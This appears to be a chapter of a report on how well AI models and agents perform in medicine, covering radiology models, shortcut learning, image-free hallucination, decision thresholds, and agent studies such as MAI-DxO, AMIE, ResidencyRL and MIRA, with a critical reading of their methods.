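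The two rankings differ because the points depend on confidence. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. If a reader is right with probability *p* and stakes *c* points, the expected gain is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*c*, or *c*(2*p* − 1). A confident answer therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The research team said several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

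Newer models have nearly closed the gap in accuracy on these cases, but they are still worse at identifying which of their answers are unreliable. The second problem may matter more for an agent, because it has to decide when to hand a case to a person. These results come from a press account, and the team has not yet published its full paper. The *HealthAgentBench* examples use a newer model, but they compare its answers with reference labels, not with radiologists' readings of the same scans.

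A specialized model did better than general-purpose models on a British radiology exam, according to its maker, Harrison.ai. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 practice sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays, each sheet marked out of 125. No general-purpose model passed any of them. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), reports a median score of 86.5 for its specialized model, against an average pass mark of 73.2. On an older version of the exam, where about half the X-rays are normal, another version of the company's model passed 24.3% of 70 sheets, and no general-purpose model passed any. Harrison.ai ran these tests on its own product, so an independent group would need to repeat them.

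### Shortcuts in the image

An image model learns whatever helps it predict the label, even if that has nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A model could therefore score well by recognizing which hospital system an X-ray came from.

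The researchers trained a model to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of them. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it in 93% of pairs from those systems. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would have given 86%. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both original systems, the model did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on those from the original systems.

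Models can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut, and such signs seemed to inflate the Epic sepsis score. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a model that detects a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. On the same ranking measure, the model scored 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when they did not. It did worse on the patients who had not been treated yet and so needed it most.

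An agent that calls such a model receives only a probability, so it can't tell whether the result came from a drain or a marker. The MedRAX classifier was trained on X-rays pooled from several hospital collections, including the NIH's. Pooling led to shortcuts in the pneumonia study, so this classifier may use them too. To check, a hospital can test the classifier on the hospital's own X-rays and score untreated patients separately.

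### Answers without an image

A general model can also answer confidently without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. All the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions like those common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

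The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, ECG, pathology slide and skin photo that did not exist, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" or refused, but it invented a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

If an image upload fails, an agent may still report a melanoma and draft an urgent referral, a problem similar to the empty search results described earlier. Ordinary code can stop the agent if the image file is missing or doesn't open correctly, but it can't check whether the model used the image.

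To test whether a model uses the image, researchers remove it and ask the same question again. Gu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) with multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.

| Questions | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without | Gemini 2.5 Pro with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro without |
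|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 37.1% |

GPT-5 kept 96% of its score on the JAMA questions without the images, so that score is weak evidence of its ability to interpret them. On the 175 questions, both models scored about 37% without the image, while guessing would give 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. Apparently, it had been guessing from the combination of options or had seen the questions during training. With images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out.

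GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. A test that counts only correct answers penalizes refusals, although refusing is safer for a patient.

Gu and colleagues ran a more direct test on 40 questions. They replaced each image with one that matched a different option, so the correct answer changed while the text stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see the drop as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but note that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero, so the results suggest that both models often used the image, but not reliably.

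Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions from the same collection that it had not been trained on, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A high score on such a benchmark, even with a convincing explanation, is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

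*ClinEdge* (2026) grades more strictly. An expert reads the model's reasoning and fails a correct answer if it rests on a misreading of the image. This catches some lucky answers, but a model could still guess both the finding and the diagnosis from the patient's history, so developers also need to test it with the image removed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that a system combining several kinds of data should do better than one using only the best single kind, and should still work when some data are missing. For an agent that reads notes and scans, developers can check this by testing it on both together, on the notes alone and on the scans alone, and comparing the results.

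These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes invented images more often than older versions did, so a hospital shouldn't assume an upgrade will solve the problem.

### Narrow systems that read images without a clinician

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs both eyes. Without a clinician reading the photographs first, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

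*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the system's main trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites and analysed 819 of them. A specialist reading centre determined the correct diagnoses using more detailed images than the software had. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The lead author founded the company that makes the system.

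About 24% of the patients analysed had retinopathy that needed referral. At that rate, about 75% of referrals would be correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, only about 51% of referrals would be correct. Patients referred incorrectly would have an eye examination they didn't need, which takes time and money but is unlikely to harm them.

The narrow design made this trial possible. The question was always whether an adult with diabetes had more than mild retinopathy, so the researchers could mark each result right or wrong. Clinics used one type of camera and retook photographs that the software flagged as poor quality, which kept the images similar to those the software was built for. The referral rule also made the effect of each error clear before the trial began. A false alarm meant an unnecessary eye appointment, and a missed case usually meant a delay of up to a year.

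A general agent may have to look for hundreds of findings on images from any scanner, and then decide what to do about them. The trial included about 200 patients with the disease, but its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity still ran from roughly 82% to 91%. Measuring 100 findings with the same precision could require about 20,000 positive examples, though one patient may supply several. Such a study also wouldn't test what the agent does about the findings.

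ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it classifies the X-ray as normal, and it leaves the rest to radiologists. In the Danish study described above, Plesner and colleagues ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients that radiologists had already reported. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28%.

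ChestLink's makers accepted many false alarms to miss very little. The system would have cleared 130 X-rays, or 8.5%, and 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. That is one error in 13 cleared X-rays, in a study where 72% of all X-rays were abnormal. If only 10% were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about one error in 280, and the system would clear about a quarter of all X-rays. The study measured only what ChestLink could have done, so it doesn't show what happens to patients when the system issues reports.

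Narrow models can also read ECG tracings. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model to Screen for Hyperkalemia From the Electrocardiogram* (Galloway, Valys and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to detect high potassium in patients with kidney disease. At three sites, its sensitivity was about 90% and its specificity was between 55% and 63%. With that many false alarms, it couldn't replace a blood test. For the woman with a potassium of 6.1, a negative result would make it somewhat more likely that her reading was falsely high, but the agent would still need the repeat test.

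## How does an agent decide which test or treatment comes next?

In the potassium case, the repeat blood test makes sense because a normal result would change the plan, since the woman could probably keep taking her spironolactone. Since the 1970s, physicians have had a mathematical rule for choices like this that weighs the probability of disease against the harm and benefit of treatment. Most LLM agents don't calculate these quantities. They choose the next step by generating text about the case, sometimes dividing the work among several roles or searching clinical guidelines. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated patients.

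### Probability and the treatment threshold

Suppose a physician thinks there is a 20% chance that a breathless patient has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. A blood test for clots has 95% sensitivity and 45% specificity, so it misses few clots but gives many false alarms. All the figures in this example are illustrative. If *p* is the probability of disease before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a positive result:

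P(disease | positive) = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

This formula gives the positive predictive value, which here is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.44), or about 30%. For a negative result, the same calculation gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.36), or about 2.7%.

Whether 30% is high enough to treat depends on the treatment. Blood thinners can prevent a fatal second clot, but they can also cause serious bleeding. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot and *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't. The expected value of treating is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and treatment is better than no treatment when this is above zero, which means

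*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published this threshold, the probability of disease above which a physician should treat, in 1975. If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. When the probability of disease is 20%, the physician should treat if no test is available. A negative test result would lower the probability to 2.7%, and the physician should then withhold treatment. The test is worth considering because a negative result would change the decision.

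The same test can be pointless for another patient.

| Probability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result | Can the test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 8.3% | No, both results stay below 10% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 30% | Yes |
| 60% | 14% | 72% | No, both results stay above 10% |

With a 10% threshold, this test can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 6% and 50%. Even within that range, its benefit must outweigh its drawbacks. Among 1,000 patients who start at 20%, testing first would spare 360 people without a clot from treatment and leave 10 people with a clot untreated. If *H* is the harm of needlessly treating one person, the net gain is 360*H* − 10 × 9*H*, or 270*H*. Testing is worthwhile unless its drawbacks for each patient exceed about a quarter of *H*.

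The threshold also varies between patients. If a recent stomach bleed makes blood thinners three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%. The physician should then withhold treatment when the probability of a clot is 20% and start it only after a positive test result. Two physicians can agree on the probability of a clot and still disagree about treatment because they weigh the harm of bleeding differently.

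In practice, a positive result usually leads to a CT scan, so the value of the first test depends on what comes after it. Let *V*(*p*) be the value of the best plan at probability *p*. It equals the value of treating, of not treating, or of the best available test, whichever is largest. The value of a test is the average of *V* after its result, minus the cost of the test. *V*(*p*) quickly becomes hard to compute. With ten possible tests, there are 720 possible sequences of three different tests, even before counting their possible results.

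*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces computer programs based on this theory back to the 1960s. Some reached expert level in fields such as kidney disease and pathology, but few were widely used, partly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease.

### One model in a loop

An LLM agent doesn't need such a table of probabilities. In the simplest design, which developers often call ReAct (for "reason and act"), the model writes a few sentences before each tool call about the information it has and what is missing. It may write that a clot is "unlikely but should be excluded" and order a scan. The agent doesn't assign a probability to "unlikely" or compare it with a threshold. The order may still be right, because the model learned from a great deal of text by physicians who had weighed such choices.

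Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test how well models choose their own questions and tests. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second LLM has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the published case doesn't include a test, this LLM invents a result that fits the case, since "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third LLM grades the final answer, and the researchers add up the price of the tests and $300 for each visit.

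With simple instructions, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, but at an average cost of $7,850. The researchers noticed that it tended to stick to its first impression. It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it had listed, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A more structured system asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

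### A panel of roles

That second system was MAI-DxO, in which one LLM plays five roles that debate each step. One role lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for invalid test names and contradictions. This is closer to the textbook method than the simple loop is, but the model estimates the probabilities itself, and the quality of its test choices depends on how accurate those estimates are.

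| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, mainly because they could have found the published cases. In ordinary practice, they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. They also worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap between the physicians' and models' scores, since the models did slightly better on the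 recent cases. Memorized answers are also an unlikely explanation, because many of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

A more serious limitation is that the test included no patients who were healthy or had a complaint that would pass without treatment, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false positives, which would be more common in an ordinary clinic. The dollar figures also leave out pain, waiting time and the risks of a biopsy. Spending can also shift from one kind of test to another. Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that the MIRA agent ordered more blood tests but fewer scans than physicians did.

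### A fast agent and a slow one

After making a diagnosis, a physician has to decide which drug to start, when to check whether it works and what to do if it doesn't. These decisions can stretch over months. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE system designed for them. It has two agents because a patient in a chat expects an answer within seconds, but a careful plan takes longer.

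The fast agent talks to the patient. It plans, drafts and revises each message, and it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. The slow agent writes that plan by searching 627 guideline documents, selecting about six, drafting four plans and merging them into one that cites the guidelines. This takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. After the conversation, the slow agent writes a final plan based on everything the patient said.

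The study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. Actors played the patients in 100 cases, each with three visits by text chat. They did each case once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada, who could consult the same guidelines. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

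At the first visit, the specialists rated AMIE's plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Topol gives 98% and 81% for the third visit. In the earlier preprint, Palepu and colleagues reported 88% and 74% for the first visit, and no significant difference in overall appropriateness after that. The preprint used 10 specialist raters, while the published version, according to Topol, used 30 physician raters. This may explain the change, and it suggests that the percentages depend a good deal on who does the rating.

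AMIE's clearest advantage was the detail in its treatment plans. Topol describes a case where the physician wrote "give an antibiotic", while AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and the number of days, and added a check for penicillin allergy. Specialists found AMIE's treatments precise enough in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 67%. But a physician who writes "give an antibiotic" in a study questionnaire probably knows the dose, so part of this gap may reflect how much each side wrote. Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor quoted by The Decoder, attributes many of the reported advantages to precise and complete plans rather than clear differences in clinical correctness.

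AMIE also followed guidelines more closely, which Topol thinks has both benefits and drawbacks. Guidelines address the typical patient and can't account for every patient's history, fears or costs. Under the threshold rule, following a guideline amounts to using an average *H* and *B*. A patient with a recent stomach bleed may need a different decision, and a rating scheme that rewards agreement with the guideline could penalize the physician who makes that decision.

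The journal's peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026) contains further objections. One referee read two complete cases and thought the physician in one had jumped to a diagnosis without asking enough questions, which would make the human baseline too weak. The referee also tried AMIE and compared its many unfocused questions to those of a medical student. In another example, the slow agent's reasoning about a patient with depression included teaching the patient the signs of heart attack and stroke, which was irrelevant to the case. The final plan was appropriate, but the referee argued that such errors would sometimes lead to a wrong one. The study can't show how often that would happen in practice because its patients were actors. A separate study has tested AMIE's history-taking in a real clinic.

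### How much does the extra structure add?

Another referee asked whether AMIE's results came from its two-agent design or from the underlying model. In response, Google's researchers reran the 100 cases with different combinations of models and agents. This time an LLM played the patients, and an LLM judge rated the results. The supplement to the published paper gives the share of visits rated favourably.

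| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, full AMIE design | Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, full AMIE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 77.7% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0% | 82.3% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Compares reasonable options | 60.3% | 72.7% | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The design lost most of its advantage with the newer model. The gain in monitoring fell from 15 points to 5, and the gain in comparing options fell from 12 to 3. The version that was compared with the physicians used Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training. In this rerun, it produced an appropriate plan in 72.3% of visits, a much lower rate than the newer model achieved with only a basic prompt.

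This comparison probably exaggerates the newer model's lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and graded the answers, and LLM judges can favour text that resembles their own. Scores above 90% also make it hard to measure any gain from a better design. The researchers also left out the ratings on guideline use, which they had built the slow agent to improve.

Other results also suggest that extra structure adds little to a strong model's accuracy. On 300 questions about US drug labels, with the labels available, AMIE running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.3%, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 76.3% for GPT-5 alone. MAI-DxO also improved weak models more than strong ones. It raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost of o3's tests by 40%. The structure seems to help a strong model more with restraint in ordering tests than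 with medical knowledge. A plan with a reference beside each step may also be easier for a clinician to check, even if the plan is no better.

### Learning doses from past records

MAI-DxO and AMIE use an LLM's general knowledge to choose a treatment. Another approach is to learn a policy from what happened to earlier patients. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state a patient can be in. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It used intensive care records to learn how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis.

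The AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states based on their measurements. For each state, it looked for the treatment that led to the best survival, choosing among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for every four-hour period. The researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose physicians gave the doses the policy would have chosen.

That pattern doesn't prove the policy's doses are better. Physicians often depart from their usual doses because a patient looks sicker than they would expect from the measurements, so the patients whose doses differed from the policy's may have been sicker in ways the record doesn't show. The TREWS sepsis study had a similar problem.

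Even with a perfect record, there may be too few patients to learn from. To estimate how a new policy would have done, researchers can give each past patient a weight:

*w* = product over all decisions of π(*a* | *s*) / μ(*a* | *s*)

Here π is the probability that the policy would choose action *a* in state *s*, and μ is the probability that the physicians would. If the policy always picks one dose, π is zero for every other dose, so a patient whose physicians gave a different dose even once drops out of the estimate. With one decision every four hours, three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. If physicians agreed with the policy 60% of the time at each decision, independently, only about 1 patient in 10,000 would match on all 18, or about two patients in a database of 17,000.

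Researchers can train a second model to predict what would have happened under other doses. But the predictions are least reliable for doses that physicians rarely gave, and a policy that chooses the dose with the best predicted outcome tends to pick those. If three patients received an unusual dose and all survived, the dose looks excellent. More records won't help if none of the patients in them received the treatment in question.

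### Practising on simulated patients

In a simulation, an agent can try an unusual choice and see the result without harming anyone. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash this way on about 57,000 invented cases. An LLM plays the patient, and the agent can exchange up to 60 messages with it before submitting a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan.

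One simulated patient is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips. She is polite but says little. If the agent asks about her medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and she gives its name only if asked. The pill is lisinopril, which the potassium patient also takes, and it can cause swelling that blocks the airway. In the example, the agent asked for the name, made the right diagnosis, advised her to stop the drug and referred her to emergency care.

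After each conversation, LLM judges score the agent's work against the reference answers for the case. The management plan counts for three-ninths of the main score, the diagnosis for two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and style for one-ninth each. The full score is 3 points. Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient loses 3 points, and inventing clinical information loses 2. The agent attempts each case several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from its better attempts.

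The agent also loses points for long conversations, starting at 30 turns. Without this penalty, it asked about every symptom it could list. The penalty discourages extra questions, much as the cost of a test does in the decision rule, but the agent never calculates what an answer would be worth.

Liévin and colleagues compared the trained agent with the original model on 200 new cases in which patients hid information, played down symptoms or were difficult in other ways.

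| Share of difficult cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, with at most minor omissions | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended an unsafe action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained agent still missed a warning sign in almost a third of these cases, and the drop in unsafe actions could be due to chance. The judges used the same scoring method as in training, so some of the improvement may come from learning what scores well. A blinded comparison on 97 other cases is better evidence. Physicians preferred the trained agent's work 87.6% of the time.

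On the AMIE cases, the trained agent's score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, while its score for diagnosis and management decisions barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%. An LLM judge also gave these scores. The gain in management reasoning suggests that practice can still improve a recent model, even if AMIE's two-agent design added little to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

ResidencyRL's simulator does not model what a treatment does to the patient's body, so a drug the agent prescribes cannot raise the simulated patient's potassium or cause bleeding. The agent can try any treatment, but the reward tells it only whether its plan agrees with the reference answers and whether the judges consider the plan appropriate for the case. The AI Clinician, by contrast, learned from real deaths and recoveries but could not try a dose that physicians hadn't given. Gemini models wrote ResidencyRL's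 cases, played the patients and graded the plans, so if they share a mistaken belief about a drug, training could reinforce it.

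## How well do agents handle whole cases in simulated patient records?

To handle a whole case, an agent has to question the patient, fetch results, reach a diagnosis and place orders. Two 2026 studies tested this in simulated hospital systems containing real patients' data. In one, an agent called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of emergency cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians. In the other, the best of 12 models completed only 46.3% of longer tasks taken from specialist consultations.

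### A simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism or pancreatic cancer. The study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, but MIRA ran on models from 2024, GPT-4o with o1-preview for planning.

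MIRA started each case with only the patient's main complaint. It could then question a second LLM, which played the patient and had only the history from the real patient's record. If the history didn't contain an answer, the simulated patient said it didn't know.

MIRA also had 11 tools, which let it request a physical examination, blood tests, urine tests, microbiology tests and scans, look up earlier records for the cancer patients, prescribe drugs, search for and book procedures, write a plan, and admit the patient. Together, the tools offered more than 85,000 options, but over 80,000 of these were procedure codes, which MIRA could search by description. The list of blood tests had 246 entries. The software blocked any code that wasn't on the list, so MIRA couldn't request a test that doesn't exist.

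In a typical appendicitis case, MIRA took a history, wrote a plan, and requested the physical examination, then blood tests, then a scan. It started medication, booked the operation, adjusted the drugs around it, and ended the case by admitting the patient. All the test results came from the real patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

Two groups of physicians in Germany worked through 311 of the same cases, with the same simulated patient and the same tools, but on a screen that looked like an ordinary EHR. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other had four residents, one radiologist and one specialist in blood diseases and cancer. Within each group, only one physician saw each case.

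### Better diagnoses, and more blood tests

| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Ordered the blood tests in the real chart | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Ordered the scans in the real chart | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's lead in diagnosis was statistically significant against both groups. But the board-certified group had four physicians, who each handled about 78 cases, so one weak or hurried physician could have lowered the group's score noticeably. The significance test compares cases and doesn't account for the chance that these four were unrepresentative.

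MIRA's accuracy across all 574 cases was 88.9%, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. The largest gap between MIRA and the physicians was in pancreatitis, where MIRA was right in 95.2% of cases, the board-certified group in 78.6% and the mixed group in 61.9%. Physicians usually confirm pancreatitis with a blood test for lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, so a physician who didn't order that test could easily miss the diagnosis. The study doesn't establish how much of MIRA's lead came from ordering more tests.

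In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's referees objects that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive." Ferber and colleagues reply that the extra tests were cheap blood measurements, that MIRA ordered slightly fewer scans than the physicians, and that it still ordered only about half of the blood tests the real patients had.

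The physicians' low numbers may partly reflect the software. Hospitals usually bundle blood tests, so a single click on "blood count" returns many values. The simulation had no bundles, so the physicians had to tick each value separately, while MIRA could list 20 codes as easily as 10. A referee asked the team to survey the physicians about how realistic the simulation was, but the team declined because too much time had passed for reliable answers.

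To compare the orders with the real charts, Ferber and colleagues used a measure called Tversky distance. If *m* is the number of tests that match the chart, *e* the number of extra tests and *u* the number of tests in the chart that nobody ordered, then

distance = 1 − *m* / (*m* + 2*e* + *u*)

A lower distance means closer agreement, and each extra test counts twice as much as a missed one. For blood tests, MIRA's distance was 0.607 and the board-certified group's was 0.784.

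This measure penalizes extra tests only if the Boston physicians hadn't ordered them. The average chart had about 36 blood values. A physician who orders only ten of them has a distance of 1 − 10/36, or 0.72. One who orders 18 of them plus four others has a distance of 1 − 18/40, or 0.55, which is a better score. But if the ten tests were enough to make the diagnosis, the first physician did the better job. The distance measures how closely someone followed one hospital's habits, not whether they ordered the right tests.

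MIRA also requested more of the procedures that the real patients had, 53.5% compared with 38.3% for the board-certified group. It booked all 124 of the keyhole appendix removals. Its drug choices followed current guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. The procedure and drug comparisons cover only patients whom MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly.

### Prescriptions, admissions and changed patients

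A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, looking for six kinds of danger. The physician found no serious drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function, no allergy conflicts, no risky combinations of drugs that affect heart rhythm and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. Three patients had duplicate treatment, which the physician considered clinically reasonable in all three cases, but thought the instructions could have been clearer.

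In a separate check of the same patients' 468 prescriptions, 11 had the wrong number for the dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by vein. A referee called the sample limited for an autonomous agent. Although the review found no serious errors in 56 patients, the true rate could be several percent. The team later counted duplicates across all of MIRA's prescriptions, but the published review of the other dangers still covers only those 56 patients.

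All 574 patients had been admitted to hospital, and the main test ended with an admission, so it couldn't measure whether MIRA would send the right people home. After two referees pointed this out, the team built 80 more cases, half with pneumonia and half with pulmonary embolism. They started from 20 real patients and wrote four versions of each case, including some in which the patient was well enough to go home. They then gave a modified MIRA the option to discharge patients.

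| | Needed admission | MIRA admitted them | Could go home | MIRA admitted them anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

MIRA admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed, but it also admitted 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. An unnecessary admission is usually safe for the patient, but in a full hospital it takes a bed that someone else may need. Standard severity scores determined the correct answers. MIRA never received the scores, but it could obtain the measurements used to calculate them, so these cases were probably clearer than many real ones.

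The team also changed the simulated patient's behaviour in six ways, with 80 patients for each change. In the first five, the patient was very anxious, was convinced they had cancer, was convinced they were healthy, spoke only German, or spoke only French. The sixth was "sex bias", which the paper describes only as "different sex". Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points with this change, and by less with the others.

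When researchers run six comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so they require stronger evidence from each. Ferber and colleagues used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by six. This raised the p-value for the 10-point drop from about 0.02 to 0.129, above the usual limit of 0.05. The published numbers are consistent with nine patients losing a correct diagnosis and one gaining one.

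The evidence does not fully support Ferber and colleagues' conclusion that MIRA's performance was stable. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points, and 80 patients are too few to rule out a real effect. A hospital would want a larger test of this change before relying on the agent.

### What the referees objected to

The referees reviewed several versions of the paper, and the study changed a good deal between them.

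| Objection | What the team changed or answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o graded the work of an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. | A physician regraded samples from each type of task and agreed with the LLM judges 94.5% to 100% of the time. The team found no sign that the judges favoured MIRA. |
| The medication score rewarded listing every drug. A physician who wrote "continue home meds" got zero. | The team counted that phrase as a full match and moved the comparison out of the main paper. |
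| Four of the six physicians were residents, and none was board-certified in emergency medicine. | The team added the board-certified group. It replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine and that residents do most of the work in its emergency departments. |
| The team had removed ambiguous cases. | The team replied that it had removed cases with missing data, not cases that were hard to diagnose. |
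| If the real patient never had a test, a request for it returned "N/A". | The team kept this rule. It argued that an LLM might invent wrong results, and that tests are sometimes unavailable in real hospitals. |
| The simulated patient told a clearer story than a real one would. | The team checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis. It also added a warning to the paper. |

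The medication score depended heavily on the scoring rule. In the first version of the paper, MIRA matched 94.6% of the patients' regular drugs and the physicians matched 5.1%. Once "continue home meds" counted, the board-certified physicians differed from the record in 11.5% of decisions. Nearly all of the original gap came from not counting that phrase, which physicians use every day. The team agreed that the task measures how complete the documentation is, not clinical skill.

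MIRA led the original six physicians by about 17 percentage points but led the new, board-certified group by about 10.

I find the team's answer on ambiguous cases only partly convincing.

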